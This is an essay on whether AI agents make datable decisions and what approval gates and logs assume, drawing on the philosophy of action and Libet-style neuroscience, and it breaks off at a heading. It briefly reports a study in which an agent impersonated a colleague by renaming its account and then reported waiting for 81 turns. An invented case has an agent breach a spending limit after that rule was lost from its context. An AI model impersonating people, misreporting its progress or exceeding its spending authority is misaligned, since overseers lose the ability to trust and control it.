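# Is there a moment when an AI agent decides, and what does oversight assume about it?

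## What happens in an AI agent's run, and what could count as a decision in it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Companies use agents to write software, search records, deal with customers and buy goods. One task can involve hundreds of small steps of reading, planning and acting. Most of those steps change nothing outside the computer, but a few do, such as sending a payment or placing an order with a supplier. If one of these turns out badly, people want to know when the agent decided to do it.

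Much of the oversight of AI agents assumes that they have a *decision point*, a single identifiable event that settles what the agent will do. Developers build approval prompts that stop an agent just before it acts, and logs that list its steps so that someone can later find the decisive one. Many legal rules also assume a decision point, because they depend on what a wrongdoer had in mind at the time of the act. Whether agents have decision points depends partly on how they work and partly on what "decide" means.

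### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that continues text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model calculates how likely each token is to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. Along the way it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which researchers can read and alter. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same text can lead to different continuations.

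The model itself retains nothing from one use to the next. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, calls such models "stateless" and explains that the surrounding software has to store the conversation and feed all of it back in every time. All the text the model can read at a given moment is its *context*.

Willison also shows how a program that only writes text can act. The context includes instructions for using a weather tool. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and the city. Software detects the tool call, looks up the weather, and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from the updated context. Running code or sending a payment works the same way. The fixed instructions, tool descriptions and software around the model make up the *scaffold*, which many developers call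 the "harness".

A *step* is one pass through the loop, in which the model reads its context, writes some reasoning and an action, and receives a result. The reasoning text is called the *chain of thought*. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the steps continue until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. A *run* is everything an agent does on one task, from first instruction to last output. Research papers often call this a "trajectory", and some developers use "run" more narrowly. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide to agents that sleep until an event wakes them, treats each waking stretch as a separate run, so one long task may contain many.

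What an agent does next depends on what is in its context, which changes constantly. When the agent searches files or a database, the scaffold adds the results to the context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent starts each session by loading up to 200 lines from a file of notes it saved during earlier tasks. The scaffold also inserts reminders that the user didn't write, for instance that a file has changed since the agent last read it. Codex has a tool for writing and updating a task plan. The plan is also text in the context, and it affects later steps only because the model reads it there.

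A long run can exceed the maximum size of the context. Developers usually handle this with compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the text with a summary once it passes some threshold, and the run continues from the summary. In the tests of *SkillHorizon* (2026), a set of long business tasks for agents, the threshold was 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that compaction may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises them to put standing rules in a separate file. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) traces much of the difficulty of long tasks to similar failures, in which an agent no longer has an accurate list of what the task requires and what it has already done.

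An agent can also pass part of its work to a *sub-agent*, a second loop with its own context. In Claude Code, the sub-agent's tool calls stay out of the main context, and only a summary comes back. A choice the sub-agent made can therefore appear to the main agent as a fact.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the median turn in Claude Code, the work between a user's message and the agent's reply, lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. By November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's newest models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

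The length of a run is a poor guide to how much the agent changed outside itself, though. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a 22-minute run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

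### An invented purchase

Agents that buy things are a convenient example because an order is a definite act with a price. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock. It gets quotes, chooses a supplier, asks a manager to approve the price, places the order and tracks it until the goods arrive, which can take weeks. The case below is simpler and invented.

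A manufacturer asks its purchasing agent to restock air filters for the workshop at a good price. The opening message includes a rule that orders above $10,000 need the finance manager's approval. The run then goes as follows.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The agent reads the request, checks the stock and plans to buy 400 filters. |
| 3 | It searches the company's files for suppliers and retrieves a list that is two years out of date. |
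| 4–8 | It reads the long catalogues of the suppliers on the list. |
| 9 | The context reaches its limit and the scaffold summarises it. The summary keeps the request and the prices but omits the spending rule. |
| 10 | The agent rewrites its plan: buy in bulk where the discount is good. |
| 11–20 | It compares discounts, delivery dates and storage space. |
| 21 | It drafts an order for 1,200 filters at $12 each from a supplier called Northgate. |
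| 22 | It places the order. |

The order comes to $14,400 and breaks the rule. Several things had to go wrong together. The original 400 filters would have cost $5,600 at Northgate's ordinary price of $14. The company's current list includes a supplier that charges $8, and even 1,200 filters from that supplier would have cost $9,600. If the rule had still been in its context, the agent might have stopped to ask.

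### Five dates for one decision

Developers use the word "decide" freely. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code uses the phrase "Claude decides" and explains that "it's the model doing the reasoning", which identifies the part of the system that decides but not when it does so. For the filter order, "the agent decided" could mean at least five things.

It could mean that an internal state of the model had already fixed the choice, whether or not any text showed it. Suppose researchers recorded the model's activations at step 21 and found that, before it wrote its first word of reasoning there, they made an order for 1,200 filters from Northgate almost certain. It would not be fully certain, because chance plays a part in the choice of each token. In that case, the agent decided at the start of step 21. Experiments would have to show how early anyone can detect such a state in a real model.

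Someone reading the log would more naturally locate the decision in a sentence near the end of the reasoning at step 21, where the model writes that it will order 1,200 filters from Northgate. The plan at step 10 included buying in bulk but no supplier, quantity or sum, so this is the first sentence to state the order. It comes a few hundred words after the activations had fixed the choice.

Others would say the agent decides only when it acts. Before step 22, the order is only a draft, which the agent could still revise or leave unsent. At step 22 the model issues the tool call that places the order, and software passes it to the supplier. This moment is the easiest to identify, because the scaffold has to recognise a tool call to carry it out.

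The fourth meaning depends on what would have happened otherwise. Because a model's output varies, an engineer can return to an earlier point of a run and let the same model choose again, a method called *resampling*. Suppose an engineer does this twenty times from the start of each step. From step 10, nine of the twenty new runs settle on a smaller purchase within the limit. From step 11 or any later step, all twenty end in an order above $10,000. The *point of commitment* is the latest step at which resampling still measurably changes the outcome, here step 10.

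That is well before the model's activations fixed on this particular order. The new plan, the old prices and the missing rule were enough to produce some order over the limit, but the twenty runs from step 11 need not all buy the same number of filters from the same firm. In discussing how to diagnose failed runs, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) similarly ask at what point the failure became inevitable, in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Answering this takes a lot of computing. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) inserted advice at every step but the last of 1,864 real runs to see where it would help, which took about 82,000 continuations.

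The point of commitment also differs from the *point of no return*, the moment after which nobody can stop or undo the action. If Northgate lets customers cancel within two hours, the point of no return comes two hours after step 22. Resampling doesn't show whether a person could still cancel the order, because it only tests what the agent would do if it chose again.

Finally, the decision may be something that observers ascribe to the run afterwards. Three weeks later, the company's auditor finds the invoice, reads the log and writes that the agent "decided to disregard the spending limit" at step 9. At that step the scaffold made a summary, with no reasoning about the limit. The auditor picked step 9 because it makes sense of what followed, and another auditor might have picked step 3. Researchers who trace agent failures have tried to make such judgements less subjective by defining a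 *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In this fifth sense, the run contained no decision until someone described it as containing one, which happened at the audit, even though the auditor places the decision at step 9.

### What depends on the date

The date matters most immediately to whoever has to approve the order. An *approval gate* is a place where a run stops until a person or another program allows the next action, and somebody has to choose where to put it. Claude Code offers several arrangements, including one where the agent asks before each file edit or shell command and one where it proposes a plan before it edits anything. For the filter order, a gate on each action would stop the run at step 22 and show the finance manager a supplier, a quantity and a sum of $14,400. The manager could refuse, but would see no sign that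 the supplier list was old. A gate on the revised plan would stop the run at step 10, while the outcome could still easily change, but the plan to buy in bulk would not include a sum. The stakes are higher for an order than for most of what a coding agent does, because Claude Code can restore files that the agent has edited but, according to Anthropic's guide, cannot reverse actions on remote systems.

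Record keepers need different evidence for each meaning of "decided". A list of tool calls is enough to show that the order was placed at step 22. Finding the announcement requires the reasoning text, and products differ in what a user can read. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's machine. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary with an encrypted part attached. Its compacted contexts also include an encrypted item, so a user may be unable to check whether a given rule survived compaction. To find the point of commitment, an engineer would need to be able to restart the run from any step, with the same context and supplier prices as at that step. An ordinary log doesn't record the model's internal state. Huo and colleagues list the contents of each step in a recorded run, which include the agent's reasoning, its proposed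 action, the action it took and the result, but not activations.

Who is to blame can also depend on when the agent decided. Suppose the purchasing department noticed the old supplier list and replaced it while the agent was at step 15. If the agent decided at step 10, it relied on the only list the company had given it, and the fault seems to be the department's. If it decided at step 21 or 22, the correct list had been available for several steps and the agent never looked again, which suggests the fault lies with the developers who built it without a final check. The timing would also matter to a supervisor who came on duty at step 12, after the first of these possible decisions but before the others.

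## Is deciding a momentary act of the mind?

Asking whether the purchasing agent decided at step 10 or at step 21 makes sense only if deciding happens at a particular time. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something on purpose, disagree about whether human decisions happen this way. Many hold that a decision is a brief act of the mind. Some agree that it is brief but deny that it is an act, because it comes to a person at the end of deliberation. Others think that rational conduct consists of long pursuits, and that no theory built from brief events can account for it.

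### Forming an intention

In *Deciding* (2003), the philosopher Alfred Mele treats a decision as a momentary mental action in which a person forms an intention. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, and it normally triggers and guides that action. Deliberation comes before the decision and can go on for weeks. Mele also distinguishes forming an intention from acquiring one passively. A woman who reaches her own front door intends to unlock it, but she probably didn't decide to, since she was never in any doubt.

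An action can come much later than the decision to do it. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Mele's essay on experiments that try to time decisions in the brain, contrasts an intention to click "save" now with an intention to fly to Brussels in three days. Someone who decides on the flight has finished deciding three days before she boards. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) gives a faster example. In the 1987 NBA finals, Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left. He decided not to take it, moved closer and shot four seconds later.

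Much of this account's appeal is that it locates people's control, which matters if they are responsible for what they control. In a review of one of Mele's books for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Derk Pereboom gives the example of a hockey player who can't fully control whether she scores, because the goalkeeper may save the shot, but who seems to control whether she decides to shoot. Pereboom writes that in deciding, an agent *settles* what happens, meaning she determines which action occurs and makes the difference between that action and its alternatives. He agrees with Mele that this is direct control, unlike gathering evidence or weighing reasons, which only prepare for a decision. So anyone judging the player can ask what she knew and wanted when she decided, and can treat whether she scored as partly luck.

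A decision could happen at an exact time and still lack this kind of control. Pereboom imagines someone whose moral reasons favour one option and whose selfish reasons favour the other equally strongly. Nothing else about her makes either decision more likely, so each has a probability of one half. She then decides at a definite time, but nothing about her settled which option she would choose. Pereboom calls this the "disappearing agent" objection. It is aimed at one theory of free will, on which events such as beliefs and desires cause free decisions without making them inevitable. Mele answers that deciding is itself a way of settling the matter, so nothing is missing. Pereboom replies that if control is a matter of causes, as Mele believes, then some cause must settle which decision she makes, and in this case none does.

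### What guides the choice?

Shepherd finds a more general difficulty, which arises even when the options are not evenly matched. When people do something on purpose, they usually have an intention that specifies what they are trying to do. Johnson intended a hook shot, and that intention guided his movements and let him tell whether they were going right. If deciding is also something people do on purpose, we would expect an intention to guide it too. But before Johnson decided to pass up the first shot, he didn't intend to decide to pass it up. If he had, the matter would already have been settled. He intended only to decide what to do. That intention fits every option equally well, so it can't have guided him to one of them, and it remains unclear how he controlled what he decided.

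Shepherd borrows the philosopher Jenann Ismael's image of someone trying to follow the path her own footprints make in the sand. She can't stray from the path, but it can't guide her.

Existing preferences don't fully explain what guides people's decisions, because deliberation changes preferences. Someone who pictures an option in detail may notice a feature she had overlooked, or find that the option disgusts her, and she still has to judge when she has thought about it enough. A standing wish to do whatever is best isn't enough either, because it doesn't determine what is best. The philosopher Hugh McCann proposes that every decision contains an intention to decide exactly as one does. Shepherd objects that if this intention arises only with the decision, it remains a mystery how anyone controls its formation.

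In *Deciding: how special is it?*, Mele (2021) argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do that very thing, and that this happens in ordinary decisions and in some other kinds of action. On his account, deciding is therefore not a unique exception, but this doesn't explain what guides the act of deciding.

Galen Strawson explains the missing guidance more simply by arguing that most decisions are not actions. He compares thinking to throwing a dart. The throw is an action, but the dart's entering the board is not a further action. Similarly, a person can set her mind to a problem and drag it back when it wanders, but then she has to wait for the result. Strawson calls this "mental ballistics" and describes the choice that arrives as a "distinctively rational reflex". He allows that a few decisions may involve a real act of commitment.

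In *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Seli (2017) objects that Strawson sets the standard for control too high. Strawson in effect requires people to produce a thought directly, without doing something else to bring it about, and Seli argues that even setting one's mind to a problem fails that test. Strawson also appeals to his own experience, in which thoughts seem to just appear, but Seli suspects this experience is partly a product of Strawson's theory. In one experiment Seli cites, people who had read essays against free will showed a weaker sense of control over their movements, measured by how close together in time an action and its effect seemed to them. This is only indirect evidence about thoughts, because the experiment tested physical movements.

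*Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, by Wu, takes a more moderate view. For Wu, people control the features of their behaviour that their intentions specify, and the other features are automatic. A practised pianist intends to play a certain piece, not to use a certain finger for each note, so she controls the playing while the fingering is automatic. In the same way, a person who deliberates intends to work out what to do and then does so, which makes deliberating an action under her control. But Wu assumes that nobody can intend in advance to decide on a particular option, so which option she decides on is automatic. He calls deciding "the automatic culmination of an extended action". He thinks we should expect this of a reasonable person, because once she sees that the reasons favour an option, she has nothing left to do. He calls these matters difficult and his thoughts on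 them preliminary.

Shepherd's own answer relies on an analogy with skill and an example from the philosopher Randolph Clarke. Sue is dancing freely to the Grateful Dead, and at one point she swivels her hips. She does it on purpose but without planning it. The swivel comes from her general intention to dance, her stock of practised movements, and her attention to the music and the other dancers. Shepherd thinks deliberation works the same way, with imagining, comparing and hypothesising in place of dance moves. Forming an intention is another of these operations, and people can perform it whenever they see that the time has come.

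In Shepherd's account, attention explains why someone forms one intention and not another. He describes a shopper called Dave, who can't choose between whole milk, which he enjoys, and skimmed milk, which would help him lose weight. Suppose Dave's attention settles on the skimmed milk, or on a reason in its favour, and he recognises that buying it is a good enough plan to adopt. His intention to decide what to do then produces a new intention, which takes its content from the plan he was attending to.

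Shepherd also challenges people who, like Wu, accept that deliberating is an action. If the comparing and imagining are things Dave does, the last operation in the series would seem to be something he does too. Once the control problem is dealt with, Shepherd doubts that there is a convincing reason to treat it differently.

This is a good reply, but it makes the moment of decision depend heavily on what precedes it. On Shepherd's account, the content of the decision comes from recognising that a plan is the one to adopt, and recognising is not obviously an act. Someone sympathetic to Strawson could say that the recognition settled the matter and that forming the intention merely recorded it. Dave's case is also complicated by his promise to his wife to stop buying whole milk. If he forgets and buys it anyway, he may later think that he deliberated badly, and the fault lies in his failure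 to remember, not in how he finally formed the intention.

Shepherd and Wu both describe an event at which deliberation stops and an intention begins, so their disagreement matters less than it seems to for someone who only wants to know when a decision happens. They disagree about when the agent exercises control. Shepherd places some of it at that moment, while Wu spreads it over the preceding deliberation.

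### Cakes, novels and electric shocks

Sergio Tenenbaum thinks a theory of rational action shouldn't start from moments. In *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), which summarises his 2020 book, he claims that nobody can explain what makes conduct rational by looking at moments of decision one at a time. His view still allows that people sometimes make up their minds in an instant.

Tenenbaum argues mainly against decision theory, which holds that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He describes a commuter who daydreams on the subway until he reaches his stop. At every moment the commuter could have marked a student's paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. According to decision theory, he risked falling short of ideal rationality each time he failed to consider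 these options. Tenenbaum thinks there was nothing wrong with the trip, since the man was on his way to work and got there.

In Tenenbaum's theory, the basic unit is the pursuit of an end over time, and the main principle is that a rational agent takes sufficient means to her ends. It follows that she shouldn't pursue ends she can't achieve together. Most ends are partly indeterminate, because people leave open what will count as achieving them. Someone who sets out to write a book hasn't fixed exactly how long or how good it must be.

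Suppose a man is baking a cake. He turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and then measures the flour. Tenenbaum calls this a "gappy" action, because the man is baking a cake the whole time but not everything he does is for the sake of the cake. The cake still limits what he can do in the gaps, so he has to say no if a friend asks for help moving house.

A man who is making a cake and enjoying a radio programme would always prefer to listen for another millisecond, since one more millisecond will never ruin the cake. But if he always acts on that preference, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that the man may turn off the radio at many different points, even though he would prefer to go on listening, and that he must do so at one of them, though not at any particular one.

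If the man listens until it is too late, he was not rational over the afternoon as a whole, but we can't find a moment in it when he was irrational. In Tenenbaum's terms, rationality over an interval does not "supervene" on rationality at each moment within it, which means that all the facts about the separate moments don't settle whether he was rational over the whole interval. Similarly, on a larger scale, someone writing a novel can take today off and still be writing it, and the same is true tomorrow and the day after. If she never finishes, there may be no day for an investigator to identify as the one on which she made the wrong decision.

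The obvious objection is that there must be a last moment at which the man could stop listening and still bake his cake, even if he doesn't know when it is. Tenenbaum answers with a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A scientist offers a woman $100,000 to permanently wear a device that gives her electric shocks, with a long series of settings from very mild to agonising. Each time she moves up one setting she gets another $100,000, but she can never move down. She can barely tell one setting from the next, if at all, so each step up looks like a good deal. But at the highest settings she is in such pain that she would give back all the money to be rid of the device. Her preferences are circular, because she prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers setting 0 to the highest.

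A decision theorist has to hold that there is some last setting at which the woman with the device may stop, and that going any further is irrational. Tenenbaum finds this very hard to believe, and compares it with a single offer. Suppose another woman's bad back already hurts exactly as much as that last setting would, and a company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic product that will make the pain worse by one unnoticeable step. Surely she may accept, yet she would be taking on the same added pain for the same money as in the supposedly irrational step. Tenenbaum explains that the two women are engaged in different things. The woman with the device is also pursuing a life without much pain, and her series of choices as a whole bears on that end, so she has reason to stop somewhere. The single offer doesn't threaten that end.

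This argument counts strongly against judging a long course of action by checking each choice separately. It shows less about whether there are decisions. The woman with the device may well make a separate, datable decision at every setting, even though none of them, taken alone, is the mistake.

Two other critics question how much guidance this gives a person. Erasmus Mayr objects that "take sufficient means" doesn't help someone on a beach who is wondering whether to read another chapter of *War and Peace* or go for a swim. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) replies that no further guidance is possible. A nervous skydiver at the open door of a plane needs to jump soon enough, but no theory could name the exact moment.

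Chrisoula Andreou suggests that a person who watches television instead of writing her book might already be irrational at that moment, because she is frittering away her life, even though nobody could tell from that moment alone. Tenenbaum responds that frittering away one's life is unlike crossing a street. Someone can be crossing a street even if she never reaches the other side, but if the television watcher later reforms and writes her book, she was not frittering away her life. If he is right, some descriptions of what a person is doing at a given time depend on what she does years later.

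### Intentions with nothing to show yet

Tenenbaum's theory has the most difficulty with plans that a person hasn't begun to act on. He treats an intention to do something later as an action that begins with a gap in activity. On this view, someone who resolves in winter to get fit next summer is already pursuing fitness. Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, asks how we could identify such an action. A gap in baking a cake comes between activities such as whipping the eggs and measuring the flour. A gap with no activity around it doesn't look like an event in the outside world, and what exists so far seems to be in the person's mind.

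Another critic raised a similar case, about a swimmer who intends to enter a race. Tenenbaum answered that intentions usually show up in conduct sooner than one might think. If the swimmer turns down a party because it clashes with the race, she has already started taking means to her end. This answer covers many cases, but not that of someone who intends to swim and has had no occasion to act on it. Tenenbaum says that how we describe her matters little. It matters quite a lot for dating decisions, however, because a moment of deciding would be the only thing that had happened.

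Haase also doubts that a policy is one long action with gaps in it. Suppose a person's policy is to break up fights. If the active parts of the policy are the times she breaks one up, then continuing the policy would seem to require her to find some fights, or even start them. Tenenbaum generally answers such objections by saying that he is offering a theory of rationality, not a complete account of what actions are, and that a distinction matters to him only if it changes what a rational agent should do.

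Their disagreement about procrastination bears more directly on whether inaction can hide a decision. Tenenbaum thinks a procrastinating writer can be plainly irrational, because she keeps typing sentences whose only purpose is to finish a piece of work, but doesn't do enough to finish it. Haase replies that the writer may have other purposes, such as protesting against the deadline or enjoying work she is in no hurry to end. Tenenbaum answers by changing the example from a book to a grant proposal, since hardly anyone writes half a grant proposal for its own sake. That seems enough to show that irrational procrastination exists, though an observer might find it hard to tell whether a particular case is irrational.

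*Rational powers and inaction* (Paul 2023) concentrates on uncertainty. Tenenbaum's principle applies most neatly to people who know how to achieve their ends, but most people who want to write a successful book have no idea whether they can. Tenenbaum says these people are *trying* to write a successful book, which is a different action from writing one and has its own standards. Paul objects that people who really try to do something judge themselves by whether they succeed. Someone who hopes to finish a marathon avoids staying out all night beforehand because she might fail to finish, not because she might fail to count as having tried.

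In reply, Tenenbaum distinguishes doing from trying because they rule out different things. He cites a case of Michael Bratman's, in which a player wins a video game by hitting either of two targets, but the game shuts down if both are about to be hit. It makes sense for the player to try for both targets, since each shot will probably miss, but it would be incoherent for the player to be hitting both. The example supports the distinction, but it doesn't show that a marathon runner measures herself by effort instead of by the finishing line.

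Paul has another example that Tenenbaum's reply doesn't address. She intends to walk to the library if her friend Ivy is there, but she doesn't know yet whether Ivy is, so she is still on the sofa. She could hardly be described as walking to the library. Yet she already has a commitment, and it would be irrational for her to do something that made the walk impossible.

Paul also thinks Tenenbaum hasn't explained how people manage to do *enough* of what their ends require. He allows them to reconsider and put things off, provided they don't do so too often, but Paul wants to know what stops them. Perhaps the best way to avoid too many lapses is to treat every lapse as a failure, even if that rule is stricter than reason demands. Tenenbaum's theory has room for something like this, since he recommends "intermediate policies", such as writing 2,000 words a week, to people who know they are likely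 to drift. But someone has to adopt such a policy and stick to it, and that sounds a good deal like making a decision.

### Deciding now and filling in later

In Bratman's theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), a decision happens at a particular time, but not much has to happen at that moment. Philosophers had often explained action by beliefs and desires alone. As Ally explains in *Action, Reason and Will*, Bratman adds intentions, which he sees as parts of plans that coordinate what people do and limit what they consider later.

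Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her brother in Lisbon in June. Her plan is only partial, because she hasn't chosen a flight or a hotel, but she now has to find a way of getting there. The plan also rules out some options, so when a colleague proposes a meeting in London the week of her visit, she doesn't weigh it up from scratch. And she tends to stick to the plan, rather than asking herself every morning whether to go, unless something gives her reason to reconsider. The point of planning is to let people with limited time settle some questions early and build on the answers.

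She decided on Monday to visit her brother, even though most of what she ends up doing, including what she spends, comes from choices she makes in April and May. This fits both Mele's idea that an intention begins at a moment and Tenenbaum's idea that people work out their ends as they go along. "When did she decide?" can therefore have several correct answers, depending on whether the question is about the trip, the airline or the price.

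Tenenbaum doesn't think plans need special rules. In his view, the demands Bratman places on them already follow from the principle that people should take sufficient means to their ends, and they apply equally to someone in the middle of baking a cake. Paul sides with Bratman about people who give up an end whenever it becomes difficult. Such a person never fails to take the means to an end she still has, so she doesn't break that principle. Tenenbaum discusses an example, a coward who sets out to find the Holy Grail and loses interest on hearing of a dangerous rabbit. He says she breaks no rule of reason but has a weakness of will, which limits what she can achieve. Paul finds it more natural to say that people are under some rational pressure to stick to their decisions, even when those no longer look attractive.

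The pressure can't be absolute. If the woman's brother moves to Oslo in May, she would be foolish to fly to Lisbon just because she decided to on Monday. Bratman's theory therefore makes reconsidering, or failing to reconsider, as important as the original decision. When she should have reconsidered may be much harder to date than when she made the plan.

### What a model would need

Finding a decision of Mele's kind in the order for air filters would require finding a state in the model that works as an intention. The state would have to be absent while the agent was still comparing suppliers. Its arrival would have to end the comparison and cause the later steps to work toward the purchase from Northgate. It wouldn't be enough for the order to have become very likely, since the woman at her front door is very likely to unlock it without deciding to. The state would also have to last from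 the draft at step 21 to the order at step 22. Since the model retains nothing between uses, the text of the draft would have to produce the state again.

Shepherd's account also requires that a general aim of working out what to buy steer the comparison, and that something like attention pick out the Northgate offer as the one to adopt. (Language models do have a component called "attention", but the shared name is no evidence that it plays this role.) Wu's account requires less. If the task governed the comparing from step 11 to step 20, that comparing could count as controlled even if the choice of Northgate simply resulted from it. Pereboom's worry applies especially strongly here, because chance plays a part in each token a model writes. If Northgate and a rival had come out exactly equal, a random draw might have picked the name. The draw would have a precise time, but it would be odd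 to say that the agent had exercised control in it.

Tenenbaum's theory requires a single agent that pursues the same ends from the first step to the last, rather than an inner event of this kind. The summary at step 9 makes it doubtful that there was such an agent, because once the spending rule had dropped out of the context, keeping to it may no longer have been one of the agent's ends. If the agent is just the model reading whatever text it currently has, that end was gone, and nothing in the later steps conflicted with it. If the agent is the whole system over the whole run, including the scaffold and the company's instructions, it pursued a purchase that was incompatible with one of its own ends, even though each step may have been reasonable given the text available at the time.

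Bratman's theory fits the revised plan at step 10 rather well, since the plan fixed the choice to buy in bulk but left the details open. The resampled runs all broke the limit but could differ in the details, roughly as one would expect with a partial plan. But the old prices and the missing rule might have produced the same result without any commitment to the plan. The plan would count as an intention only if the agent treated it as settled in later steps, by looking for ways to carry it out and not reopening the question without a reason. An engineer could test this by leaving the plan in place and adding a slightly better offer for a small order. An agent that switched at once, and switched back when the offer changed again, would have a plan in its context but no commitment to it.

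## Do people and organisations decide at moments that can be dated?

Philosophers who describe a decision as a brief event rarely try to time one, but neuroscientists have been trying since the 1980s, mostly by studying simple movements with no important consequences. Researchers who study organisations have looked for the moment of decision in meeting minutes and interviews, and some have concluded that there often isn't one. People still hold each other responsible, so it is useful to know how they do this without a clear moment of decision.

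### Timing a flick of the wrist

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) reported the best-known experiment in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*. People flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face. After each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. The researchers averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements. When people hadn't planned ahead, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved. The reported wish came only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain "decides" to act before the person is aware of any decision.

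The times people report are unreliable. Mele, who treats a decision as the momentary forming of an intention, once took part in a Libet-style experiment and noticed no wish to move. He recalls in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, a collection edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020), that he started silently saying "now!" to himself before each movement so that he had something to time. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) pooled such experiments in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*. The results largely agreed with Libet's, but there was little evidence on the crucial time gap, and its size was very uncertain.

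Experiments by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller, which Mele describes, also cast doubt on the idea that the start of the build-up marks a decision. Trevena and Miller asked people to press a key after about half of the tones they heard, without making up their minds beforehand. Brain activity in the second before the tone was the same whether or not a press followed. Muscle activity began about 150 milliseconds after the tone, so a decision prompted by the tone took far less than 550 milliseconds to produce a movement.

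In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) suggest that most of the build-up is noise. Activity in the brain's motor system constantly drifts up and down. In their model, when people have agreed to move at some point soon, they keep this activity fairly close to a threshold until a random rise carries it across. In each short interval Δt, the activity *x* changes by (*I* − *kx*)Δt plus a random amount, where *I* is a constant push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Schurger and his colleagues use the word "decision" only for the moment when activity crosses the threshold, which they place about 150 milliseconds before the person presses a button.

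The smooth build-up then comes from how researchers average their recordings. They take only the stretches that ended in a movement and line them up by the moment of movement. Each stretch ends at the threshold, so the average climbs towards it. The average leaves out similar rises that fell back.

Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 of 16 participants who showed one. In a second experiment, they interrupted people with clicks at random times and asked them to press the button as soon as they heard one. If the noise is always there, people should respond fastest when their brain activity already happens to be high. The fastest third of responses did follow a build-up that began well before the click, although participants could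 not have predicted the click.

Schurger and colleagues say that this shows only that the readiness potential *could* reflect noise. It also does not rule out a weaker, earlier sign of a decision. Reviewers of a later study, *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, raised that possibility, warning that a method can detect the large signals around a movement but miss smaller ones before it.

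Even an early signal that predicts a choice may not be a decision. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press several seconds later, but their predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mele thinks they may have detected a slight leaning towards one button rather than a decision to press it.

### The last chance to stop

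Researchers can also study the timing by testing how late a person can still cancel a movement. In an experiment described by Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, twelve people played a game against a computer, though the researchers dropped two because their readiness potentials were too weak. A light turned green, and after about two seconds the players could press a pedal with one foot whenever they liked, unless the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random. The researchers used recordings from this stage to train the computer to detect readiness potentials, and from then on the computer turned the light red when it detected one.

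The players pressed before the red light in 66.5% of trials when the lights were random, and in 31.9% when the trained computer timed them. Before the last stage, the researchers told the players that the computer was predicting them and asked them to be unpredictable, but the figure hardly changed (30.8%).

The players almost never moved if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles would have become active. If it turned red later, they couldn't help starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before pressing the pedal. So people can still prevent a movement from starting after the readiness potential begins, but only until a point of no return. Other researchers, using a different method that *Probing for Intentions* discusses, put that point at about 130 milliseconds.

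The experiment measures how late an outside signal can still prevent a movement, not when the players decided. That limit depends partly on how fast people can notice a red light and stop a foot. Suppose one player decides a full second before moving and another only a quarter of a second before. A red light 300 milliseconds before the movement would stop both, though only the first has decided by then. If they react equally fast, they have the same point of no return even though they decide at different times.

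In about 30% of trials the light turned red and the player didn't move. The player may have cancelled a movement in some of these trials and never have been about to move in others. When the trained computer controlled the light, the recordings before these red lights looked like those before real movements. But if Schurger and colleagues are right, activity that had risen by chance and would soon have fallen back would look much the same.

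The 200-millisecond figure also summarises many trials. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a later discussion of the experiment, says the point of no return probably varies, and that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial when it has passed. It advises against letting a machine trigger critical actions as soon as it detects that someone is about to act, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

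### Choices that matter

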